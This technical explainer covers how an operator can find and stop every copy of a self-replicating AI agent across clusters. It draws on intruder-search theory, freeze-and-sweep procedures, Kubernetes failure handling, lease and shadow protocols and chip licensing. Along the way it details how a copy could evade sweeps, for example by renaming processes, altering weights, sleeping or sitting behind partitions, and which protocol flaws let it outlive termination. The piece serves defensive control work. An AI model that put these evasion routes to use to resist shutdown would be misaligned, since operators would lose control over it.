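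The full method also sends one message over every link in each direction, or 999,000 messages for 1,000 hosts that can all reach each other. A standing order that the operator sends directly to each host takes 1,000 messages. Murphy and Picco describe a version that covers only links an agent has used. In the example, 12 copies making six moves an hour in total could use at most 144 links in a day. If an agent arrives on a new link at a host that is ahead in handling messages, the host briefly freezes that agent until those messages have arrived on that link too. This version can't follow an agent that starts a process on another host without using the migration software, because no host then records that the agent used the link.

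### Searching for an invisible intruder

Mathematicians have studied what a search can guarantee when no host helps by holding agents or storing orders. *An annotated bibliography on guaranteed graph searching* (Fomin and Thilikos, 2008) credits the first mathematical formulation, in 1976, to Torrence Parsons, who was inspired by an article in a cavers' journal about finding someone lost in a system of dark caves. A graph here is a set of points joined by links, which can stand for caves and tunnels or for hosts and network connections. The searchers have to catch an invisible, arbitrarily fast intruder whatever it does. A cleared part of the graph counts as contaminated again if the intruder could return to it without meeting a searcher.

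Nisse (2018), in *Network Decontamination*, works through the simplest cases. On a path, one searcher is enough, because it can walk from one end to the other and the intruder cannot get past. On a ring, a single searcher never makes progress, because the intruder can come round behind it. Two are enough if one stays put as a guard while the other goes all the way round. In a fully connected network of n hosts, where every host links to every other, n searchers are needed if n is above 3. Barrière, Flocchini and colleagues (2002), in *Capture of an intruder by mobile agents*, studied searchers that are themselves programs and have to travel from host to neighbouring host.

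An operator can query any host directly, so a sweep is closer to the game in *Searching for an Intruder on Graphs and Their Subdivisions* (Bernshteyn and Lee, 2021). In each round, the searcher inspects any k hosts, and then the intruder stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring host. On a path, k must be 2. The searcher inspects hosts 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, so each round rechecks the one cleared host that the intruder could have re-entered. On a ring, k must be 3 because the intruder could re-enter the cleared stretch from either end.

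In the fully connected case, k has to equal n. If the searcher inspects 999 of 1,000 hosts, the intruder may be on the remaining one and can move to any of the other 999 before the next round. Every host is then suspect again, no matter how many rounds the searcher plays.

In a fully connected network, the number of hosts the searcher must inspect per round falls from n to n − 1 if the intruder has to move after every round (*Hunting a rabbit*, 2025). With 1,000 hosts, the searcher can inspect the same 999 twice, because an intruder on the remaining host has to move onto one of them in between. Under the same rule, inspecting one host per round is enough on a path, and *Hunting Rabbits on the Hypercube* (2017) shows that two are enough on a ring. An AI agent doesn't have to move, so the operator has to plan to inspect all n hosts in each round.

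| What the intruder can do | Path | Ring | Fully connected, n hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run any distance at any time unless a searcher blocks the way | 1 | 2 | n (for n above 3) |
| Stay or move to a neighbour after each round | 2 | 3 | n |
| Has to move to a neighbour after each round | 1 | 2 | n − 1 |

For networks of irregular shape, there is probably no quick way to work out the smallest number of inspections per round that is enough. Ben-Ameur and Maddaloni (2026) prove in *PSPACE-completeness of the Hunters and Rabbit game* that deciding whether a given number is enough is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The result holds whether the intruder has to move or may stay where it is.

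Most clusters are close to fully connected, since any host can usually open a connection to any other. An operator can send 1,000 queries at once, but that alone doesn't meet the conditions of the result for such networks. The game has exact rounds in which nothing moves during an inspection, while real checks finish at different moments and copies may be in transit. To get the guarantee, the operator has to ban migration and new starts from the first check to the last, which in effect puts a guard on every host at once.

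The results also apply to the worst case, an intruder that always makes the best move. Twelve copies that a scheduler moves to balance the load are much easier to find, and two or three quick sweeps would probably catch them all. A freeze is justified if the agent may be avoiding the search, or if missing a single copy would be serious.

### Freeze, sweep and release

The procedure assumes that the operator has settled what counts as a copy and has a complete list of hosts. The operator can't freeze or check a host that isn't on the list. Dobrev, Flocchini and colleagues prove a related limit in *Mobile Search for a Black Hole in an Anonymous Ring*, which studies programs that search a ring for a host that destroys visitors. If the programs don't know how many hosts the ring has, no method is sure to find the destructive host, because there may be more hosts beyond a slow link.

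1. **Freeze.** The operator tells all three schedulers to start nothing new and move nothing, suspends scheduled jobs and automatic replacements, and tells each host to refuse incoming agents. Closing the scheduler is not enough, because an agent with a password for another host can log in and start a process there directly.
2. **Confirm.** Each host acknowledges the freeze. The operator treats a host that has not acknowledged as unfrozen, even if only the acknowledgement went missing.
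3. **Clear the links.** The operator cancels transfers in progress or waits for them to end, and treats both the old and the new host as occupied.
4. **Sweep.** The operator checks every frozen host, in any order, and stops each copy on the spot or isolates it for investigators. Running copies can still do damage during a freeze, so the hosts with recent location records come first.
5. **Remove the triggers.** The operator deletes scheduled starts, restart rules and stored images of the agent, and leaves a standing order on each host to refuse it.
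6. **Release.** The operator lifts the general freeze only after checking the last host.

The operator can freeze each host just before checking it, instead of freezing them all at the start, as long as each one stays frozen until the sweep ends. A copy can then move only among unchecked hosts. If the checks run at a steady pace, each host is frozen for about half the sweep on average. The operator can also close the connections between the three clusters, then freeze and sweep one cluster at a time, keeping the connections closed until the last cluster is done.

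Programs that are already running continue during a freeze, but work that needs to start or move has to wait. New jobs queue, services cannot add instances when demand rises, and a program that crashes stays down. If the clusters normally start 30 containers a minute, a 15-minute freeze delays 450 of them. The length of the freeze depends mostly on how thorough the checks are. Listing processes takes seconds, but reading a full two-terabyte disk at 500 megabytes a second takes over an hour. It therefore makes sense to search only for running copies during the freeze and to search the disks afterwards, while the standing order remains in force.

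The 40 unreachable hosts never confirm the freeze. If they are behind a partition, copies on them can still move among them or start new copies. Some of the 40 may also be able to contact hosts among the 960, because a host that the operator can't reach may still be connected to other hosts. A copy could then move to a host that the operator has already checked. To prevent this, the 960 hosts have to refuse all connections from the 40, even after the general freeze ends, until the operator has frozen and checked each of the 40.

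### What a sweep looks for

All of this assumes that a check can tell whether a host has a copy. That is easy if the copy runs in a container labelled with the agent's name, but without a label the operator has to look for other signs.

The list of running processes shows each program's name, the command that started it and its open files. Checking this list finds a copy that sleeps between tasks, which most other signs do not reveal. But anyone who can start a program can usually rename it, and many agents run on a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, so the name may not identify the agent. The operator should therefore also check the command and the open files, and look inside containers that belong to other programs. The list does not show stored copies.

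A fingerprint is a short number computed from a file's contents, and two different files practically never have the same one. A match with the agent's container image or weights is therefore strong evidence of a copy, even if the file has a new name. But changing a single byte changes the fingerprint, so the operator will miss weights that have been fine-tuned, compressed or encrypted, and an image rebuilt with one extra file. If the agent calls a model hosted elsewhere, its weights aren't on the host, and searching text files for distinctive sentences from its instructions may be more useful. This search fails if the agent has encrypted or rewritten those instructions.

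Large models run on specialised chips called accelerators, which are hard to use unnoticed. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the operator can compare the accelerators in use with the jobs that the schedulers have assigned to them. This works well on a cluster that does little AI work. On a cluster that serves models to customers, a copy could send its requests to a model already running there, and the comparison would show nothing unusual. A copy also needs no accelerator of its own if it uses a hosted model or one small enough to run on ordinary processors.

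Network traffic can reveal a copy that connects to the model company's servers. The traffic is normally encrypted, so the operator sees the destination, timing and amount of data, but not the content. If many legitimate programs on the cluster use the same company's models, the destination does little to identify a copy. A copy that runs its model locally may produce no such traffic, and one waiting for a timer produces none until the timer goes off.

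Of these signs, only credential use can also expose a copy on a host missing from the operator's list, because the service that accepts a key usually logs the network address of each request. If the operator gave every copy its own key, the log also shows which copy made the request. But several hosts may share one outside address, so the log may narrow the search only to a cluster. It also doesn't show copies that are idle or that use a key the operator doesn't know about.

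If the agent may have taken over a host, the operator can't trust that host's process list, file fingerprints or accelerator readings. The operator should instead rely on records made elsewhere, such as traffic measured at the network switch and key logs from the services the agent uses. The operator can also restart the host from a clean disk and inspect its old disk on another machine, but restarting erases whatever was in memory.

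## What silence from a machine shows

If 960 of 1,000 hosts answer a sweep, it can find copies on those 960. Calling the other 40 unreachable means only that the operator can't connect to them. An engineer in another building may still be able to reach some of them.

At least four conditions produce the same silence:

- The host has crashed.
- The host is slow, perhaps because it is overloaded or because someone has paused the virtual machine, and the reply will come late.
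- A partition has cut the host off.
- The program that reports to the operator has failed, while everything else on the host still works.

Red Hat, which sells a version of Kubernetes called OpenShift, produced the last of these in a test. Its engineers stopped only the kubelet, the program on each host that starts containers and reports on them. About two minutes later the cluster marked the host as not ready, and after another minute it marked the test container for deletion, though nobody had touched the container.

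A copy is "stopped" when its process no longer exists. A crash stops every copy on the host, at least until the host restarts. In the other three cases, the copies are still running or will resume.

### Why waiting longer does not settle it

The case against relying on silence has five steps:

1. The operator learns what a host is doing only from messages.
2. A message can take any length of time to arrive, and may never arrive.
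3. For any period of silence, there are therefore two possible histories. In one, the host has crashed. In the other, it is running and its messages have not arrived. The operator has received exactly the same messages in both.
4. A rule that decides from the messages received gives the same verdict in both histories.
5. If that verdict is "stopped", it is wrong whenever the host is still running. If it is "unknown", the rule never confirms a stop.

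An operator cannot confirm by exchanging messages that a copy has stopped on a host that does not respond. Chandy and Misra built a general theory on system histories that look the same from one machine, and worked out the minimum flow of information needed to establish a given fact about the other machines. To know that a copy has stopped, the operator needs at least one message that the host sent after the process ended.

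If a host stays silent, repeating the stop order does not show whether the copy has stopped. The host may have ended the copy and sent an acknowledgement that got lost, or it may never have received the order. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge*, study a harder version of this problem, in which two generals will attack only if each is sure the other will too, and their messengers may not get through. No number of acknowledgements is enough, because whoever sent the last one can't know that it arrived. An operator needs only one acknowledgement from the host, and the host doesn't need to know that it arrived.

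The simpler argument above shows that an operator can't confirm a stop. A more famous theorem is sometimes cited here, but it is about agreement among machines and doesn't show this by itself. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that if message delays have no limit and even one machine may fail, any protocol by which the machines agree on a yes or no might never finish. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, trace the result to the difficulty of telling a crashed process from one that is only "very slow".

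Step 2 applies even in a data centre, where messages are usually fast. Two seconds of silence would prove a crash if every message were certain to arrive within a second and every running host replied at once. But a partition loses messages instead of delaying them, so the usual delay doesn't predict how long a cut-off host will stay silent.

Step 1 fails if the operator can get reports about the host from another source, such as a technician at the rack, a separate controller that measures the host's power use, or the cloud company that owns the hardware. These reports are messages too, but they come from sources that still respond. The source has to observe the host directly, because a neighbouring host that also gets no reply from it may just be on the operator's side of the broken link.

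The argument also leaves out anything the host agreed to do before the silence began. For example, it may have agreed to a lease, a rule that it will end the agent at noon unless told otherwise. If the host has a trusted clock, the operator can conclude after noon that the copy has stopped. This requires a limit on how far the clock can drift, which Chandra and Toueg's definition of an asynchronous system also rules out. The operator can instead cut the host's power, a form of fencing, and then doesn't need to know which history was true.

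### Failure detectors

Silence can't prove that a machine has crashed, so most systems work with suspicion. A failure detector is a program on each machine that keeps a list of other machines it suspects have crashed. It may be wrong, it may later take a machine off the list, and detectors on two machines may have different lists. The Harvard lecture *Failure detectors* comes close to calling the term a fancy name for timeouts.

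Chandra and Toueg describe failure detectors by two properties, completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that every process that crashes is eventually suspected permanently, by every working process in the strong form and by at least one in the weak form. Working processes can turn the weak form into the strong one by sending each other their lists of suspects. Accuracy limits false suspicions. In its strong form, no process is suspected before it crashes, and in its weak form, at least one working process is never suspected. Each form of accuracy also has an "eventual" version, which has to hold only from some point on.

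A failure detector can easily be complete by suspecting every machine, or accurate by suspecting none, but neither approach provides any information. An operator who wants to conclude that a suspected machine has stopped needs strong accuracy, which Chandra and Toueg consider difficult or impossible to achieve in many practical systems.

"Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems" shows that machines can reach agreement using a detector that may keep making mistakes forever, as long as most of the machines work and the detector eventually stops suspecting one of the working ones. The algorithm treats the detector's list of suspected machines as a hint, so a false suspicion can delay the decision but can't make two machines decide differently. This protection doesn't extend to a declaration that all copies of an agent have stopped, because the declaration is itself the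 final decision. If the operator makes it because of a false suspicion, people stop looking for a copy that is still running.

When the detector in Isis, an older toolkit for distributed programs, wrongly suspected a working process, the other processes removed that process from all their groups, in effect forcing it to crash. This hid the detector's mistakes from applications. But each mistake removed a healthy process, and too many could shut the system down, so Isis had to wait more than 10 seconds before suspecting a process, according to Chandra and Toueg. Removal works when a process can do damage only through the group, but an agent with a working internet connection and a payment account can carry on outside it.

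### Choosing a timeout

Suppose each of the 1,000 hosts sends a heartbeat (a short message showing that it is running) every 10 seconds, and the network loses 1 per cent of them at random. Together, the hosts send 8.64 million heartbeats a day. The table shows how the timeout affects detection speed and the number of false suspicions.

| Timeout since the last heartbeat | Losses in a row that cause a false suspicion | Average time from a crash to suspicion | False suspicions among 1,000 hosts |
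|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1 | 10 seconds | 86,000 a day |
| 25 seconds | 2 | 20 seconds | 860 a day |
| 35 seconds | 3 | 30 seconds | 9 a day |
| 45 seconds | 4 | 40 seconds | 1 every 12 days |
| 55 seconds | 5 | 50 seconds | 1 every 3 years |

A 55-second timeout is less reliable than these figures suggest, because real losses come in bursts. A switch that is down for ten minutes loses 60 heartbeats in a row from every host behind it, which is enough to cause a false suspicion of each host at every timeout in the table. A longer timeout protects against occasional lost messages, but a network partition can outlast any timeout.

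More frequent heartbeats would speed up detection but put more load on the cluster. *KEP-589*, a Kubernetes design proposal, describes a system in which each heartbeat stored a record that could easily exceed 15 kilobytes, which was part of the reason the cluster's database could stop accepting any writes. At 15 kilobytes per record, 1,000 hosts reporting every 10 seconds would write 5.4 gigabytes an hour. Kubernetes now uses much smaller records.

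Operators also adjust timeouts by trial and error. Red Hat's *Update KCM node-monitor-grace-period to upstream default value* records a timeout that sometimes made hosts switch back and forth between "ready" and "not ready". Red Hat's *Further increase the default node-monitor-grace-period* raised the value from 50 seconds to 55 because hosts were still not staying ready for long enough. Chandra and Toueg describe a detector that automatically lengthens its timeout for a host whenever it receives a heartbeat from that host while suspecting it. If a running host stays cut off, its heartbeats never arrive, so the detector continues to suspect it wrongly.

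The right timeout depends on what happens when it expires. Thirty seconds may be fine for deciding which racks a technician should visit, since a false alarm wastes only a little time, but no timeout is long enough to justify declaring a copy stopped.

### What Kubernetes does when a host goes silent

Kubernetes uses timeouts to keep services available. Its documentation calls a host a node and a group of containers that run together a pod. With the current default settings, a host that falls silent goes through these stages:

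1. While the host is healthy, its kubelet renews a small record every 10 seconds in the control plane, the set of programs that manages the cluster. If a renewal fails, it tries again after 200 milliseconds and then at growing intervals of up to 7 seconds, according to Kubernetes' *Node Status*.
2. After 50 seconds without an update, the control plane changes the host's status from ready to "Unknown" and normally places no new pods there. It checks for this every 5 seconds.
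3. In a cloud, the control plane also queries the provider to find out whether the virtual machine still exists. If it doesn't, the control plane takes the host off its list (Kubernetes' *Nodes* describes this step and the next).
4. If the host is still silent 5 minutes after its status changed, the control plane begins to evict its pods, which means that it marks them for deletion.
5. The kubelet can't receive the deletion order, so each pod's record remains in the cluster's list, usually as "Terminating". Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations* warns that such pods may continue to run on the cut-off host.
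6. If the pod belongs to a Deployment, a type of program for which Kubernetes maintains a set number of interchangeable instances, Kubernetes starts a replacement on another host.

Kubernetes calls the record in stage 1 a Lease, but it works as a heartbeat. When it expires, nothing on the host stops.

About six minutes after a network partition begins, an agent that runs as a Kubernetes Deployment may have one copy on the cut-off host and another elsewhere. This works well for a web shop, because customers get a working server and a spare one does little harm. But it also means that Kubernetes adds copies while an operator is trying to stop the agent, unless the operator has already set the target number of copies to zero or blocked new ones from starting.

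The replacement can also mislead the operator during a sweep. Suppose one of the 12 copies was on a host that is now cut off, and Kubernetes has replaced it on one of the 960. The operator sweeps the 960, finds 12 copies and concludes that the 40 silent hosts have none, but the original is still running. The operator should therefore compare each copy's start time with the time when the hosts went silent. A copy that started six minutes into the outage is probably a replacement.

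For some pods, the cluster's list may show no sign of deletion long after contact with the host has ended. A DaemonSet, which runs one pod on every host, keeps its pods in place no matter how long the silence lasts. An owner can also set a longer delay before deletion for a particular program. The documentation gives an example of 6,000 seconds for a program that stores a lot of data on its host.

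Kubernetes also adjusts its response to the number of hosts that are silent at once. It normally evicts pods from at most one host every 10 seconds, so with 40 silent hosts in one cluster, it would reach the last about six and a half minutes after the first. If at least 55 per cent of the hosts in a zone (a part of the cloud that can fail separately) are unhealthy, Kubernetes slows to one host every 100 seconds, or stops evicting if the cluster has 50 hosts or fewer. If every host in every zone is unhealthy, it evicts nothing, assuming that the control plane's connection has failed. These rules limit the disruption from a wrong guess about why hosts are silent, but they can't identify the cause in any particular case.

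When the connection returns, the kubelet receives the deletion order, ends the pod and removes its record. Red Hat's *Exposing a configurable node-monitor-grace-period parameter* is a request for a way to keep programs from being ended or needlessly restarted at this point. Ending the pod helps an operator who wants to stop the agent, but the kubelet manages only its own pods, so a process that the agent started outside them can survive the deletion.

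### Why forced deletion can leave two copies

A pod that has been "Terminating" for an hour looks like an error in the pod list, and an administrator can clear it with a forced deletion. A normal deletion waits for the kubelet to confirm that the pod has ended, but a forced deletion removes the record without waiting. Linux Handbook's *How to Delete Pods in Kubernetes* reproduces the command's warning that the resource "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely".

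The risk is greatest with a StatefulSet, a type of program in which each pod has a fixed name and often its own storage. Kubernetes is supposed to run at most one pod with a given name. While the old record says "Terminating", the name is taken and no replacement can start. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* explains what can go wrong:

1. A partition cuts off the host running a pod called, say, agent-3.
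2. The administrator forces the deletion of agent-3, and Kubernetes frees the name.
3. Kubernetes starts a new agent-3 on another host.
4. The old agent-3 is still running, so there are now two.

The old and new copies have the same task list and may have the same keys, so both may send the same payment. The cluster's list includes only the new copy. If the old host reconnects, its kubelet will normally stop the old pod because it is no longer on the list. Until then, the operator has lost the record that would have led to the old copy.

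The documentation therefore recommends waiting for the partition to end, or confirming that the host is dead and then deleting the host's own record. Its examples of dead hosts include one that is powered down and one that is permanently disconnected from the network. Treating a disconnected host as dead is reasonable for a database, where the danger is that two instances write conflicting data. But an agent on such a host is still running. It can keep working if it has its own model weights, and the host may have a second network connection that the operator forgot.

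### What the operator can say about the 40 hosts

If each of the 12 copies was equally likely to be on any of the 1,000 hosts, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one was on the 40 hosts that went silent when contact was lost. The silence itself doesn't change this figure, but location records may raise or lower it for particular hosts.

If the 40 hosts went silent within the same minute, they almost certainly share a cause, because a cluster of 1,000 hosts that each crash about once a year sees only two or three unrelated crashes a day. Many racks hold about 40 servers, which often share both a power supply and a network switch, so the cause could be a failure of either one. A power failure would have crashed all 40 hosts and stopped every copy on them, while a switch failure would have left every copy running.

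A third party may be able to confirm that any copies on some of the hosts have stopped. Suppose 25 of the 40 hosts are rented virtual machines, and the cloud provider confirms that they no longer exist. The operator can then say that any copies running on those 25 have stopped, although the machines' disks may survive and hold stored copies. The provider's confirmation doesn't cover the other 15 hosts, which belong to the operator.

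For those 15 hosts, the operator can report when each last answered, which copies the records placed there, and which orders it has not acknowledged. The logs of outside services may also show that nobody has used the agent's keys from those hosts' addresses since the hosts went silent. That is useful evidence about damage, but it does not rule out an idle copy, which would leave the same logs.

The operator can't say that the 15 hosts are down, that they received the stop order, or that their copies have stopped. The operator also can't put a reliable upper limit on the number of copies there, even if the records show only one, because that copy may have started others since the last contact. At 2:30, the operator could accurately report that a completed sweep under a freeze left no running copies on 960 hosts, that 25 hosts no longer exist, and that the state of 15 hosts has been unknown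 since 2:05.

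## Stopping a copy without reaching it

At 2:30 the operator still didn't know whether any copies were running on the 15 silent hosts. Under passive termination, each copy needs an allowance that runs out, such as time or credit, and the operator stops the agent by no longer renewing the allowance. Once it runs out, the operator can conclude that no copies are running on the silent hosts, if those hosts received this rule before they fell silent.

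The host then needs a way to tell which copies should end. Baumann uses the word "orphan" for an agent that its application no longer needs, and "orphan detection" for finding such agents. In many older distributed systems, every process had a parent, and a process whose parent had gone was an orphan. This test doesn't work for mobile agents. Suppose agent A creates agent B, tells it to deliver its results to an agent C that doesn't exist yet, and then exits. B no longer has a parent, but somebody still wants its results, and no host can discover this by examining B. Baumann therefore gives every agent an artificial dependency and treats any agent that loses it as an orphan.

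### The energy concept

In Baumann's energy concept, an agent depends on a balance of units, which the host keeps:

1. The program that launches the agent gives it a starting balance.
2. The host subtracts a living cost at regular intervals and a further charge for each service the agent uses.
3. When the balance falls below a threshold, the host signals the agent. The agent can then send home a request for more and go to sleep, which lowers its living cost.
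4. The program at home decides whether to send more.
5. If the balance reaches zero, the host ends the agent.

When an agent creates another, the new agent's balance has to come out of its own. If a parent with 100 units gives its child 40, it has 60 left. Without this rule, an agent could create a child with a full balance, and the child could sleep until its parent ran out and then create another child with a full balance. With the rule, all the copies descended from that parent, together with the parent itself, can use no more than the original 100 units in total unless someone sends more. The balance an agent can hold also has to be limited, or it could save up enough to run for years.

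The host can check a copy's balance without exchanging messages, so the method works during a network failure. But it limits a copy's total use without fixing when the copy will stop. Suppose a copy has 600 units and uses 60 a minute when working and one a minute when asleep. It lasts ten minutes if it works and ten hours if it sleeps, and it could wake at any point. Baumann therefore gives no upper bound on how long termination takes.

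The method also requires the launching program to be available. Baumann gives the example of a program that somebody starts every other week to collect results. Somebody must either start it more often just to send energy, or give its agents energy balances too large to limit them much.

### The shadow protocol

Baumann also designed a protocol that counts time instead of use. Baumann and Rothermel (1998), in *The Shadow Approach*, give a revised version. The launching program creates a shadow, a small record on a host that is always connected to the network, and every copy depends on this record. The program itself can then go offline. With a time to live of ten minutes and a contact timeout of two minutes, the protocol works as follows:

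1. The host running a copy counts down the copy's ten minutes.
2. At zero, it sends a check to the shadow's host and starts a two-minute timer. The copy keeps running but can't migrate until the check is over.
3. If the shadow still exists, its host notes where the check came from and replies with an allowance, which is a new time to live.
4. When the allowance arrives, the copy's host stops the timer and begins a new countdown.
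5. If no allowance arrives within the two minutes, the host treats the copy as an orphan and ends it.

To stop the whole group, the operator deletes the shadow. This takes one command to one host, and the operator doesn't need to know where the copies are or how many exist. A thirteenth copy missing from every registry stops along with the other 12, provided it depends on the same shadow. The operator can also set the shadow to refuse a particular copy or give it less time.

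A new copy gets its creator's shadow and only its creator's remaining time, so if a copy has one minute left when it creates a child, the child also has one minute. If the child got a full ten minutes, each copy could create a child just before its check, and the family could keep running indefinitely without its newest copies facing a check.

The protocol can also actively terminate a copy by following forwarding pointers to it. At each check, the shadow's host learns the copy's current location, so other hosts can delete older pointers once the remaining time to live plus the timeout has passed. If a copy moves once every two hours and renews every ten minutes, the shadow's record of its location is correct about 96 per cent of the time. When the record is out of date, there is usually only one pointer to follow.

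### How long a copy can outlive its shadow

Baumann first gave the time to live as the longest a copy could survive after the operator deleted its shadow. Baumann and Rothermel revised this limit to the time to live plus the contact timeout, which is 12 minutes in the example.

Suppose the operator deletes the shadow at 12:00:00, just after a copy has renewed. The copy's host counts down until 12:10, sends a check, gets no allowance and ends the copy at 12:12. Other copies end sooner because their countdowns started earlier. On average, a copy lasts seven minutes after the deletion, and about 30 per cent have ended by 12:05.

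Part of the delay is avoidable. In Baumann and Rothermel's pseudo-code, a host that no longer has the shadow sends no reply, so the copy's host waits the full two minutes even if the network is working. If the shadow's host sent an explicit refusal instead, every copy whose host can still reach it would end by about 12:10.

The pseudo-code also allows several cases in which a copy lasts longer than 12 minutes.

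**A late allowance.** The shadow's host may send an allowance just before the operator deletes the shadow. The message can take almost two minutes to arrive without the timer running out, and the copy's host starts counting the new ten minutes only when it arrives, so the copy can survive for nearly 14 minutes. Counting the ten minutes from when the copy's host sent the check fixes this. The allowance must have been sent after the check, so a slow message can't add any time.

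**Time between hosts.** A host counts down only for copies on its own list, and it removes a copy from the list before sending it, so the countdown stops during a move. This hardly matters for 50 kilobytes of files, but a terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to move. A copy that renews at 12:00 and leaves at 12:07 would arrive at 12:20 with three minutes left, and its new host would end it at 12:25. The copy can do no damage in transit, but an operator who announced at 12:12 that all copies had stopped would be wrong once it arrived. Each further move would add another delay.

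If hosts subtract time once a minute, a copy could avoid the countdown altogether by always moving before the next subtraction. Both problems disappear if the copy carries a fixed expiry time, such as 12:10, and hosts refuse to run the copy after that time, though this requires the hosts' clocks to roughly agree.

If a host's clock runs 1 per cent slow, a 12-minute countdown ends about seven seconds late. A paused virtual machine is a bigger problem, because its countdown may stop too. If somebody resumes the machine an hour later, the copy may still have most of its ten minutes left. The host should therefore compare its clock with an outside one before giving the copy any processor time.

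The pseudo-code also appears to have a simple mistake that lets a child copy run indefinitely if its parent creates it during a check. Hosts subtract one unit from a copy's time to live and then test whether the result is exactly zero. A parent waiting for its allowance has a time to live of zero or less, and nothing prevents it from creating a child, which inherits this value. The next subtraction takes the child's value below zero, so the test never succeeds and the child is never checked, although it still can't migrate. Testing for "zero or less" would fix this, and the working system may well have done so.

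With these repairs, the bound is 12 minutes plus a margin for the clocks. If the 15 hosts that have been silent since 2:05 also lost contact with the shadow's host at that time, they have received no allowance since, and all copies on them ended by about 2:17. If they can still contact that host, the 12 minutes begin when the operator deletes the shadow.

The worst place for the shadow is on one of the 15 hosts. Copies there could keep renewing while the operator's order to delete the shadow could not reach it, and the copies on the other side of the partition would stop. The operator should keep the shadow on a host they can reach in more than one way.

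### What renewal costs

Each renewal takes two messages, a check and an allowance. With a ten-minute time to live, 10,000 copies make about 17 renewals, or 33 messages, a second. The table shows how this rate changes with the time to live if the contact timeout stays at two minutes.

| Time to live | Messages a second for 10,000 copies | Longest survival after the shadow's deletion |
|---|---|---|
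| 10 seconds | 2,000 | 2 minutes 10 seconds |
| 1 minute | 333 | 3 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 33 | 12 minutes |
| 1 hour | 6 | 62 minutes |

Shortening the renewal interval from ten minutes to one removes nine minutes from the bound and adds 300 messages a second, which an ordinary server can handle. Shortening it again to ten seconds multiplies the traffic by six but removes less than a minute, because the timeout now makes up most of the bound. If the operator launches all the copies at once, they will also renew at once, so it helps to randomize each copy's first countdown.

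Several copies on one host can share a check. If the 10,000 copies are spread evenly over 1,000 hosts, each host runs ten, and sharing reduces the traffic to about three messages a second. When two copies of the same family meet on a host, Baumann and Rothermel also let both take the longer of their remaining times. After the shadow is deleted, this can't extend the group's bound, since no copy gets more time than another copy already had.

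### Leases

The shadow protocol is a form of lease. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. Gray and Cheriton wanted to let workstations keep local copies of files without using outdated versions. A file server grants a workstation a lease of, say, ten seconds, and during that time nobody may change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation doesn't respond, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows the change, without having to determine whether the workstation crashed.

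Their lease is slightly shorter for its holder than for the server. If the server grants a term t_s, the holder may use it only for

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

Here m_prop is the time the message spends on the network, m_proc is the time each end takes to process it, and ε is a margin for differences between clocks. If a server grants ten minutes, and the message delay and clock margin are one second each, the holder stops after nine minutes and 58 seconds. If the shadow protocol had made this deduction, an allowance that arrived late would not have let a copy run longer, as long as the host knew how late it was.

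Gray and Cheriton point out that a holder with a slow clock may keep using a lease that has expired for the server, and a server with a fast clock may act before the holder's lease has expired. The opposite errors only cause extra messages. An operator stopping an agent should therefore set hosts to treat their leases as expired a little early, and wait a little past the expiry time before declaring that the copies have ended.

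Gray and Cheriton also tested how short a lease can be before renewals become a burden. They used a record of file requests on V, an experimental operating system at Stanford, in which a workstation read files about 0.86 times a second. A ten-second lease cut the traffic for keeping files consistent to a tenth of its level without leases. The server's total load was only 4.5 per cent higher than with leases that never expired. These figures are for a single workstation compiling software, so they don't carry over to agents. Still, they are a good reason to try short leases before assuming that renewals would add too much load.

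A server that loses its list of leases in a crash can wait for the longest term it ever granted, and by then every lease will have expired. Likewise, an operator who has lost every location record can work out when all copies will have stopped, using only the longest time to live, the timeout and the time when renewals stopped.

### Credentials that expire

A credential can also have a time limit, enforced by the service that accepts it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that every permission an agent holds should expire. If the agent passes a permission to another agent, the new permission may not last longer than the original. The shadow protocol has nearly the same rule for children. An agent that works for months gets repeated short permissions from a controller, and each renewal appears in a log.

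If such a permission lasts 15 minutes and the operator stops renewing it at noon, the agent can't use it after 12:15. This works even on a stranger's machine, because it doesn't depend on the host. But the process keeps running, and may use other credentials or a connection that the service checked only when it was opened. A copy might also have used the permission to create a password that could still work after the permission expires. Cancelling a credential before it expires is a separate measure, which requires the operator to reach the service.

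Few agents seem to work this way yet. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes today's usual credentials as secrets that an agent can export and use for a broad range of actions. A thief who copies such a secret can use it from anywhere. The paper proposes keeping keys inside hardware, so that an agent copied to another host could not take its key along.

### Chips that need a licence

Several proposals would put the limit in accelerators. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which a licence lets a chip do a set amount of work. The chip then stops or slows down until its operator obtains another licence. The main purpose is to make stolen or smuggled chips less useful, but the same licence could limit an agent that has its own weights and has moved to unknown machines.

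*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a version that would be hard to remove. Each chip would have thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a simple but necessary part of the computation. A block creates a random number and sends it out, an authorising body signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and increases its allowance. Each authorised operation uses one unit of the allowance, and when none are left, the block stops its part of the chip. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so restarting it does not get around the limit. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of an Nvidia H100.

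Petrie chose expiry over an "off" signal because no signal can reliably reach a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place. But the blocks count operations, so an idle chip keeps its allowance, just as a sleeping agent keeps most of its energy. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a simpler design in which the chip's firmware (its built-in software) counts clock cycles, which is closer to counting time.

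A chip licence is a blunt way to stop an agent because it affects everything on the chip. For this reason, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic and that chips should be slowed by degrees. But slowing a chip may not be enough to stop an agent from acting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme by RAND, a research organisation, in which unlicensed chips run at 1 per cent of their normal performance. An agent whose model normally takes two seconds to choose an action would then take over three minutes, but it could still send a payment.

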